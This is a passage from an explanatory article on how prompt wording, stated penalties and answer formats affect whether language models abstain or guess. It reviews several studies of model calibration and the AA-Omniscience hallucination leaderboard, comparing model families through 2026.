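| Model | Declined with free abstention | Scale | Policy temperature with stated thresholds | Largest rise in chance of declining |
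|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 1.80 | 31 points | 31 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44% | 1.49 | 29 points | 33 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 1.05 | 39 points | 25 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 0.66 | 17 points | 54 points |
| A model that follows the rule exactly | – | 1 | 0 | 100 points |

DeepSeek's scale is close to 1, which Kumaran and colleagues interpret as nearly correct weighting. But its policy temperature is high, so its decisions changed only gradually as the threshold rose. They give 76% as its even point at 80% confidence, but this figure leaves out the effect of question difficulty. With difficulty included, the fitted coefficients put the even point at about 97% for a question of average difficulty, so DeepSeek was too bold on such questions.

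Gemma looks the most responsive, but only with a different prompt from the other models. With the wording used for the others, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. The result therefore shows what a favourable prompt can achieve, but is weak evidence of how Gemma would respond to an ordinary one.

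### Verbal confidence predicts decisions better than correctness

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to rate its first-phase answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence based on token probabilities.

Even so, the verbal ratings helped predict which questions the models would decline, both when they could abstain freely and when the prompt stated a threshold. When GPT-4o could abstain freely, adding these ratings to a predictive model that already included token-based confidence and the other question features raised the reduction in prediction error from 15% to 21%. With stated thresholds, the improvement was smaller, and almost zero for DeepSeek.

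Something besides the evidence for an answer seems to affect whether a model gives it. If models declined questions based only on information about their chance of being right, a measure that barely tracks correctness shouldn't add much to predictions of when they decline. Similarly, Gemma 3's activations just before it answered predicted its later abstentions better than both confidence measures together, but they were no better than token-based confidence at predicting whether its answer was right.

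Kumaran's follow-up tested this more widely, on eight models, four of which reasoned at length. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence, then was shown its answer and had to decide whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC about 0.16 higher. Token-based confidence predicted both about equally well.

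A gap like this could arise even if verbal confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model answers whenever its rating is at least 70%, the rating predicts every decision perfectly but not correctness, because some answers rated at 80% will be wrong. Kumaran addressed this by removing the part of verbal confidence that token-based confidence could account for. In the models that didn't reason at length, what remained predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness. This supports the idea that a verbal rating partly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. However, the two questions are very similar, so a model may respond to both in the same way without having a separate sense of commitment.

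The follow-up also reduces two concerns about the original experiment. The pattern held both when Kumaran removed the cautionary wording from the prompt and when reasoning models wrote their own answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The reasoning models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in all 16 combinations tested, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. But these prompts didn't state a penalty, so the results don't show whether a model would adjust to one.

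If a model's confidence rating partly reflects its readiness to answer, the agreement between ratings and decisions in Wang and colleagues' policy consistency figures is weak evidence that the model accurately judged its chances of being right.

### Splitting the decision into separate steps

A model deciding whether to guess under a stated penalty also has to work out what the penalty implies for its answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) treats this as one of three skills, alongside answering the question and estimating confidence. Wu, Tam and colleagues tested six 2024 models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on multiple-choice questions from MedQA, MMLU and GPQA. The prompt stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal.

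In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. The models did not need to estimate their confidence to decide, because answering could never gain them anything. Yet they declined only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When Wu and colleagues kept the same payoffs but replaced the questions with pure gambles, such as choosing which of four doors hid a prize, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time.

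Comparing the gambles with exam questions shows that the presence of a question interferes with applying the payoffs, but it can't separate the difficulty of combining skills from a habit of answering. A door has a known 25% chance of hiding the prize, and nothing about it suggests an answer. Exam questions do call for an answer, and models get a great deal of practice at responding during training.

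Wu and colleagues then tried two ways of helping the models. A stepwise prompt listed the three skills as steps in a single request. Prompt chaining used a separate request for each step and passed each result on to the next request. The table gives the average score per question across the six models, with a correct answer worth 1 point.

| Prompt | GPQA, L = 8 | MedQA, L = 8 | MMLU, L = 8 | GPQA, L = 1/8 |
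|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule | −3.66 | −0.62 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| Scoring rule stated | −3.47 | −0.57 | −0.36 | 0.40 |
| Stepwise prompt | −3.43 | −0.60 | −0.39 | 0.39 |
| Prompt chaining | −1.31 | −0.16 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

At L = 8, stating the rule barely helped, and listing the steps in one prompt didn't help much either. Splitting the steps into separate prompts helped much more, but on GPQA the models still scored well below the 0 they could have earned by declining every question.

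At L = 1/8, the threshold is 11%, so even a blind guess among four options is worth making. Prompt chaining lowered the average score at this penalty because it let the models decline questions they should have answered. Most of the drop came from GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.32 with the rule stated and 0.14 with prompt chaining. It also had one of the largest gains at L = 8, from −4.27 to −0.97, so much of its improvement came from declining more often regardless of the penalty.

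The stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adjusted to the stated penalty much more when the task was split into separate prompts. GPT-4o's GPQA score rose from −3.21 to −0.05 at the high penalty (L = 8) and from 0.42 to 0.44 at the low one (L = 1/8). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from −2.50 to −0.41 at the high penalty and slightly at the low one.

One reason may be that separate prompts made explicit calculation more common. On GPQA at L = 8, GPT-4o calculated an expected value in 98% of its replies with prompt chaining but only 2% with the stepwise prompt. The calculation can prevent both needless risk and needless caution. With 95% confidence and L = 8, answering is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points. Wu and colleagues quote one reply that did this calculation and chose to answer, and another that skipped it and argued that the potential loss outweighed the gain.

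Correct arithmetic can't make up for a poor confidence estimate. With prompt chaining, GPT-4o scored −1.12 on GPQA at L = 4, compared with −0.05 at L = 8, even though the penalty for each mistake was half as large. Answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence at L = 4 and 89% at L = 8. GPT-4o's confidence probably fell between these thresholds on many questions that it was likely to get wrong, so it answered them at L = 4 and declined them at L = 8. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues found that models estimated their confidence more accurately when the second prompt showed only their chosen letter, without the reasoning behind it. That version gave better scores in 10 of 12 cases, perhaps because rereading its own argument raises a model's confidence in the answer.

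Models trained to reason at length had the same weakness. On GPQA at L = 8, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.74 and −1.41 when Wu and colleagues stated the rule in a single prompt. Prompt chaining raised these scores to −0.52 and −0.23. Both models did better than most of the earlier ones, but they would still have scored higher by never answering.

There is less evidence from newer models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) includes a pilot with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about court rulings. When no option was correct and the model should have abstained, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91% in those wrong picks. Withholding answers with stated confidence below 90% greatly reduced the errors, but finding a suitable cut-off required questions with known answers. The pilot didn't vary a penalty or test splitting the steps into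 separate prompts, so it can't show whether newer models still need that split.

### How confidence can matter when the penalty doesn't

A model's confidence can determine which questions it declines even if the penalty hardly affects how many it declines. Suppose a model faces ten questions, and its confidence in its answers is 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. At L = 1, the stated threshold is 50% but the model's working threshold is 41%. At L = 9, the stated threshold is 90% but the working threshold is only 44%. Both times, the model declines the four questions it is least confident about, although it should have declined five at L = 1 and nine at L = 9.

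A real model's confidence is only partly related to whether it is right, and only loosely predicts its decisions, so even a working threshold in the right place would leave many errors. How much the threshold responds to the prompt also varies. When the prompt stated the required threshold as a percentage, GPT-4o's working threshold moved a little over half as far as it should have. When the prompt stated only payoffs, a model had to work out the threshold, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it often didn't do so while answering a question.

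Separate prompts help with that conversion, at least in the stronger 2024 models. They may not be enough for weaker ones, since the small open models Moon tested barely responded to the stated threshold even when the prompt gave the probability.

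## How wording and answer format change willingness to guess

A prompt that states a penalty must also tell the model how it can decline, and the wording of that instruction can matter more than the size of the penalty. Moon tested the wording and the penalty separately on the 12 small open models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters and come from three training stages of four model families. Half of the prompts included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". The table shows the average share of 500 short factual questions that the models declined.

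| Scoring rule in the prompt | Without the "I abstain" line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| t = 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| t = 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| t = 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line present, abstention fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points, when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, even though this is equivalent to raising the penalty L from 1 to 9. The scoring rule made the models more cautious, by 15 to 20 points without the line and nearly 40 with it, but the effect was about the same at every threshold.

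The line also prevented heavy losses. Without it, the 12 models scored between −108 and −23 per 100 questions at L = 3, on a larger set that included these 500. With it, they averaged about +3, answering only 9% of the questions and getting 84% of those right. A model that answered exactly the questions it could get right would have scored about 47, so in avoiding the losses, the models gave up nearly all the possible gain.

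Abstention could not rise much because it was already 93% at the lowest threshold. But four of the eight other open models Moon tested declined only 38% to 63% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 with the line present. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

### Seven wordings

Moon also kept the threshold at 0.75 and changed the wording around it. One version dropped the threshold altogether.

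| Wording | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Original rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original rule: abstain below 75%, with 75% credit for abstaining | 20% |
| Answer only if more than 75% confident, with a 3-point penalty for mistakes and 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" if below 75%, for 0.75 points | 35% |
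| Say "I don't know" if you do not know (no threshold or points) | 55% |
| Original rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The "I abstain" line both gives the model words for declining and restricts the form of its reply, and Moon can't fully separate these effects. The other wordings suggest that the words matter more than the restriction. Asking for a short reply lowered abstention, while permission to say "I don't know" raised it without restricting the reply. The three wordings that contain "I don't know" also produced more abstention than the two that only told the model to abstain, though they differ in other ways.

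Asking for a short reply may have lowered abstention by leaving models less room to evade the question. In three of the four families, nearly all the abstentions without the "I abstain" line were evasive replies.

### Why frequent abstention doesn't show that a model follows the threshold

With the line added, these models declined just as often at t = 0.5 as at t = 0.9, even though the rule required much less caution at 0.5, so they were not following the rule. An evaluator who tested them only at t = 0.9 would see abstention rise from 19% to 92% when the line was added, and might wrongly conclude that they had started following it.

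Flat abstention could still be consistent with the rule if a model thought it had less than a 50% chance of being right on nearly every question. With the line present, the released version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5. When forced to answer those questions, it was right only 32% of the time, so low estimates would have been reasonable for many of them. But on the full set of 1,000 questions, it stated a confidence of at least 90% in 93% of its forced answers. Either it used that confidence to decide and ignored the threshold, or its stated confidence reveals little about how it decided.

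Declining nearly every question was too cautious at t = 0.5. Moon used recalibrated token probabilities to identify an average of 46% of the questions as worth answering at that threshold, and the models answered 71% of these correctly.

Without the line, many individual decisions also failed the monotonicity check. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, the models declined an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. The worst model did this on 40.1% of questions. The evidence is strongest for OLMo 3. When Moon counted only abstentions declared in the first sentence, these reversals affected 32% to 54% of questions for the three OLMo 3 versions but at most 2.3% for the other models, which rarely declared an abstention.

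With the line present, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions. This is partly because Moon used only three thresholds in that format, and partly because a model that declines to answer nearly every question has few decisions to reverse.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

When Moon supplied the probability on 50 questions, the models' average response to the threshold was still only 0.037, where 1 means following the rule exactly. This suggests that the lack of a usable estimate to compare with the threshold wasn't the only reason they failed to follow the rule.

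OLMo 3 gives the clearest evidence that a model can fail to apply a threshold even when given the probability. Its choices depended almost entirely on the probability in the prompt and very little on its own confidence in the answer. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about equally on both, so their confidence may have differed from the figure Moon supplied.

Moon then removed the question and the answer, and told the model only that it had a candidate answer in a quiz. The average response rose to 0.182. For Tulu 3, it rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. The models applied the rule better when they had no real question to answer, as in Wu and colleagues' comparison of gambles with exam questions.

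Two larger models did respond when the prompt supplied the probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions. When they had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line present, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4. They may have been able to use a threshold but were too sure of their answers for it to make much difference. Phi-4 stated at least 90% confidence in 95% of its forced answers, while the published scores imply that only about 78% of the answers it chose to give at t = 0.75 were right.

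Moon's results cover short factual questions and open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Moon varied the threshold only in the original rule, with and without the line, so its value might matter more with another wording. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models under the original rule, and those models did abstain more as the threshold rose.

### Payoffs, confidence and principles

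*I-CALM*, by Zong, Li and colleagues, adds three things to a prompt: payoffs for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention; a request for the model's confidence; and five principles. Under these principles, the model should be truthful, treat topics with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for its words, and value reason and clarity.

In the main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 70%. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. After each abstention, Zong and colleagues asked the model for its best guess to check whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

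The table compares the full prompt with the bare question and with a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The false-answer rate is the share of the model's answers that were wrong. The last column, calculated from the published figures, applies the *I-CALM* payoffs to all three prompts.

| Model | Prompt | Coverage | False-answer rate | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
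| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% | −5 |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" instruction | 29% | 22% | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | *I-CALM* | 56% | 36% | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" instruction | 70% | 33% | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | *I-CALM* | 71% | 32% | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 68% | −34 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" instruction | 0.2% | 12% | 40 |
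| Llama 3 8B | *I-CALM* | 45% | 52% | 21 |

The full prompt lowered every model's false-answer rate, and the answers the models withheld were mostly wrong ones. GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right. But the models still answered too often, even with the payoffs stated. A model that never answered would have scored 40 points, more than any of the three scored with *I-CALM*.

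Zong and colleagues regard the drop in coverage as desirable when it falls mainly on wrong answers, and they measure this with the share of would-be wrong answers withheld minus the share of would-be right answers withheld. For GPT-5 mini this difference was 0.44. Removing any of the three additions lowered it:

- Without the payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76%, the false-answer rate rose from 36% to 43%, and the difference fell to 0.33.
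- Without the request for confidence, coverage fell to 25%. The false-answer rate also fell, to 26%, but the model withheld many more right answers, and the difference fell to 0.30.
- Without the principles, coverage rose to 68% and the false-answer rate to 42%, and the difference fell to 0.38.

For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles improved this measure more than adding the reward for abstaining did. No single principle accounted for the whole effect in GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues also tried the prompts on other models and question sets, 15 combinations in all, and the full prompt had the best difference in 14.

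The principles resemble a cautious persona, but they describe how to behave rather than giving the model a character to play. The prompt in Wang and colleagues' RiskEval tests did assign the role of a careful expert test-taker, but abstention stayed flat as the penalty rose. Neither experiment compares a cautious role with a bold one, so they can't show how much a persona alone changes willingness to guess.

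### Rewarding abstention and penalising errors

Zong and colleagues also tested extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini using prompts without the principles. The thresholds and coverage in the table are calculated from the payoffs and the published rates.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold for answering | Coverage | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
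| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

Making the penalty 100 times larger had almost no effect. GPT-5 mini still answered about 69% of the questions, which would have lost it roughly 2,900 points per 100 questions. Making the reward for abstaining 100 times larger reduced that share to 43%, but the model should have answered none, because an abstention earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1.

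A model should behave nearly the same way under the two extreme payoffs, so a difference in thresholds is unlikely to explain the different responses. A model should still give answers it is completely certain of when an error loses 100 points, but this would explain the result only if GPT-5 mini had almost no answers with confidence between 70% and 99.4% and was certain of hundreds of wrong answers.

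Under the original rule, the threshold is also the reward for abstaining, yet Moon found that raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed the small models' behaviour. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstention at all matters more than the size of the reward. Size can still matter, since raising the reward from 0.4 to 40 changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour. That increase took the reward from below the value of a correct answer to far above it, whereas no reward in Moon's test exceeded that value, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

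The presence of a penalty may likewise matter more than its size. Zong and colleagues tested abstention rewards between 0.2 and 0.8, and at every one GPT-5 mini abstained more with a penalty of 1 than with no penalty. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number barely changed the model's behaviour, which is correct because the threshold for answering stays the same.

### When the correct option is missing

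Models don't always abstain when given an explicit option to do so. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain". Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, presents the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the prompt hid the question and showed only the options.

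*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on medical multiple-choice questions and found that adding an explicit option to abstain increased safe abstention far more than altering the questions did. The two findings are compatible, because models can abstain more often when given the option and still do so rarely.

Moon's experiment and MedQAbstain both offered the words "I abstain", but their tasks differed. Moon's models had to recall an answer, while those in MedQAbstain could pick from a list of plausible ones. Moon's questions all had answers that the model might know, so 91% abstention could be excessive. In MedQAbstain, the correct option was missing, so abstaining was always right, but the model had to notice the omission. The two also tested different models, and no experiment changes these factors one at a time.

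Models can still abstain when given a list of options. GPT-4o declined 57% of Kumaran and colleagues' four-option questions, but the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, by Kim and Jung, tests the effect of such a warning. Kim and Jung removed the correct option from maths questions, then looked at the questions each model had consistently solved when that option was present. The table shows how often four of their six main models still picked a wrong option. In the first two results columns, the prompt told the model to abstain if no option was correct, and only the penalty changed. In the last three, the penalty was 1 and only the instruction changed. A correct answer earned 4 points throughout.

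| Model | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 2 | "Maximise expected score" | "Abstain if unsure" | "Abstain if no option is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 10% | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28% | 27% | 41% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 47% | 46% | 76% | 65% | 46% |

The instruction mattered much more than the penalty, though these penalties only move the threshold from 11% to 33%. For two of these four models, telling them to abstain if unsure worked no better than telling them to maximise their score. The instruction about missing options was probably more useful because it told them what to look for. A model that has solved the problem but can't find its answer in the list may still be sure of that answer.

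Such a check is easier in maths than in many other subjects, because a model can calculate the answer and then look for it among the options. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 14% of all the maths questions but on 46% of questions from a broader range of subjects, even with the most effective instruction. The two sets also differ in size and number of options, so subject matter may explain only part of the gap.

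### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

The name of the abstention option also affects how often models choose it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions, replacing the correct answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On difficult real cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, the replacement appeared beside three wrong options, so random choice would select it 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time.

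Guo and colleagues suggest that models abstain less when an option gives them less authority. A simpler explanation is that the options mean different things. When the correct answer is missing, "None of the above" is true of the list, whereas "I don't know" describes the model and may be false if the model can work out the diagnosis.

When the list contained both "None of the above" and "I don't know", the prompt told models to choose the first if they could rule out every answer and the second if they were not certain. Across the three question sets, they chose "I don't know" only 5% to 9% of the time on average and a wrong answer 52% to 71% of the time. On the *JAMA* cases, only four of the 17 models moved towards "I don't know" as expected when given the extra option. Several others, including GPT-5.2, picked wrong answers more often.

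Adding an option to abstain can also make models abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic puzzles in which each conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The same option had little effect on four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the models abstained between 0.2% and 7.4% of the time.

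When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", abstention changed by at most 6.2 points, and one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Relabelling the puzzles' options as A, B and C also made little difference. The difference between the puzzles and the multiple-choice sets may therefore come from the kind of question, since the puzzles require long chains of deduction and most of the multiple-choice sets rely more on knowledge.

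Ling and colleagues argue that much of this abstention doesn't reflect genuine uncertainty, because the models got about 66% of the puzzles they had abstained on right when they had to choose between true and false. But guessing would get 50% right, so if the models either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew only about a third of the answers. An average success rate of 66% would justify answering at L = 1 but not at L = 3, so whether the models abstained too much depends on the penalty, which the prompt didn't state.

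In logic puzzles, "Unknown" can also mean that the given facts don't settle the matter. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen it, the models attributed the choice to the puzzle rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. They were wrong about the puzzles, but they may have meant "Unknown" as an answer rather than a refusal to give one.

### What a prompt writer can control

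Naming a reply that counts as declining can greatly raise or lower how often a model abstains. Asking for the model's confidence, or describing when it should decline, can make abstention better targeted. The amount of abstention is hard to predict, however. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama 3 8B answered almost none.

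In Moon's test, a request for brevity more than halved abstention, and many applications include such a request for reasons unrelated to abstention. Someone who needs a particular threshold therefore has to test the complete prompt on questions with known answers, using the final application's model and reply format.

The test should cover at least two thresholds and compare each with the model's accuracy on the questions it answers. With the "I abstain" line, Moon's models were right on 82% of the questions they answered at t = 0.5 and 81% at t = 0.9. At t = 0.5, their accuracy was well above the threshold, so they were probably withholding answers worth giving. At t = 0.9, it was below the threshold, and they lost about 5 points per 100 questions. Changing the number in the prompt would fix neither problem. The alternatives are to train the model differently, apply the threshold outside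 the model, or split the decision into separate prompts, which helped the stronger 2024 models.

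## How model families differ in willingness to guess

When models get the same questions and the same prompt, differences in how often they decline come from the models themselves. The company Artificial Analysis has compared models this way since November 2025, using its AA-Omniscience benchmark. At launch, Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, and Google's Gemini models guessed at most of the questions they couldn't answer. A year later, the leading Gemini models had lower hallucination rates than the leading Claude models.

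### The benchmark and its prompt

Jackson and colleagues used a software agent running on GPT-5 to generate the questions from authoritative sources in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The agent revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on one source's wording. The researchers tested the questions on models from many laboratories to keep the set hard. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

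The prompt names the topic and instructs the model to give the answer without explanation. It also instructs the model to say if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because that is better than a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues describe this as an instruction to answer only when confident, but the prompt doesn't mention confidence, a penalty or the 50% threshold that the scoring implies.

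The grader counts some guesses as abstentions. In one of its worked examples, the model answers that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, then suggests two names. The correct grade is "not attempted". Hedging like this lowers a model's hallucination rate even though the user still sees a guess.

Small gaps between models mean little, because chance alone could produce a one-point difference. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each, the standard deviation of the score was below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, since a single question out of 6,000 moves the published index by more than 0.005. On the published scale, the standard deviation is less than half a point.

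In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000, called version 1.1, and now calls the index the net score. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new questions, and corrected faulty ones.

Dropping easy questions from a benchmark lowers a model's net score even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a net score of 40. If the benchmark drops 30 of the questions the model got right, the model has 30 right and 20 wrong out of 70, and its net score falls to 14. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate leaves out correct answers. New and corrected questions can move both figures in either direction. Most models scored lower on version 1.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose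 from 43 to 46. Artificial Analysis warns that the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Scores on the old version have a similar but smaller problem, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grading model from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in Artificial Analysis' (2026) June test and 43 in the August standings, and the new grader may explain some of the increase.

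### Two ways to reach the top

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. (These standings predate the newest models, including Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November.)

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so 22% of its replies were wrong. It declined or gave a partly correct answer to the other 10%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 69% (22/32) of the questions it didn't get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.

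For Gemini 4 Carbon, the published figures are the net score and a hallucination rate of 11%. If C is its accuracy in per cent, its wrong answers are 0.11 × (100 − C), so

C − 0.11 × (100 − C) = 54.

This gives C = 65/1.11, or about 59%. The table compares the two models. The last three rows show the same replies rescored at other penalties.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
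| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly correct | 10% | 37% |
| Correct as a share of correct and wrong answers | 76% | 93% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Score at L = 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Score at L = 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score at L = 9 | −130 | 18 |

Claude Fable 5.1 ranks higher when the penalty L is below about 0.54, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranks higher above that. Even the comparison at L = 0 doesn't show which model knows more, because Gemini 4 Carbon would match Claude Fable 5.1's 68% if it answered the questions it had skipped and got about a quarter of them right.

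Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious, with a hallucination rate of 4%. It wasn't among the top three, so its net score was at most 46. By the same equation, its accuracy was at most about 48%, so it answered at most about half of the questions. If its accuracy was close to 48%, it would overtake Gemini 4 Carbon at penalties above about 4.

AA-Omniscience also counts towards the company's Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of models that creates different incentives. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and 100% minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answers to one in every 100 questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the composite, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, which would subtract about 0.11 points. Its composite score would therefore fall slightly even though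 it knew more. For Gemini 4 Carbon, an extra answer raises the composite if its chance of being right is above about 58%. The composite has no single threshold above which answering helps, because the effect of an extra answer depends on how the model already behaves.

### How the families changed places

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates: 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and 48% for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. Google released Gemini 3 Pro later that month, and it took first place on the net score, but it was no more cautious than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for all three.

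Gemini 3 Pro led because it knew more. Its accuracy was 54%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, while no model in the launch results had exceeded 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had a hallucination rate of 88%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro must have given at least 54 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Gemini 3 Pro gave about 40. Google DeepMind (2025) also reported that the error rate on FACTS Parametric, its own test of knowledge held in the model, fell by 35% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. A laboratory can therefore truthfully report a large drop in factual errors for a model that guesses just as readily as before.

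The table follows one prominent model per family through the next year. All the figures are hallucination rates.

| Family | November 2025 | Spring 2026 | September 2026 | 1 November 2026 (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4.1 Opus: 48% | Opus 4.7: 36% | Fable 5.1: 73% | Fable 5.1: about 69% |
| Gemini (Google) | 3 Pro: 88% | 3.1 Pro: 50% | – | 4 Carbon: 11% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-5: 81% | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6 Astra: at most 63% | – |
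| Grok (xAI) | Grok 4: 64% | Grok 4.20: 17% | – | – |

The spring figures for Claude, Gemini and GPT come from *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a compilation on the blog of CodingFleet, a vendor. They fit the scores that Artificial Analysis published. For example, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so 37% of its replies were wrong, which is 86% of the 43% that weren't correct. The limit for GPT-6 Astra follows from Artificial Analysis's September standings, which gave it a net score of 44 and an accuracy no higher than Claude Fable 5's 65%.

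The new question set can't explain the reversal between Claude and Gemini. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was 73% on the old version of the test and about 69% on the new one. That difference is much smaller than the gap between either figure and Gemini 4 Carbon's 11%.

Some leaderboard entries are unreliable, though. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, which is probably a mistake. Combined with its 36% accuracy at launch, that rate would have given it a net score of 36 and first place, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33.

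When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to one of the newest Claude models, an older model sometimes answers instead, and Artificial Analysis counts that answer in the newer model's score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls the results blended scores. In the June test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Claude Fable 5. Even if all of those answers were wrong, Claude Fable 5's own hallucination rate would still be about 51%, so the blending doesn't explain why it guesses so often.

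### A family trait or a setting of each release

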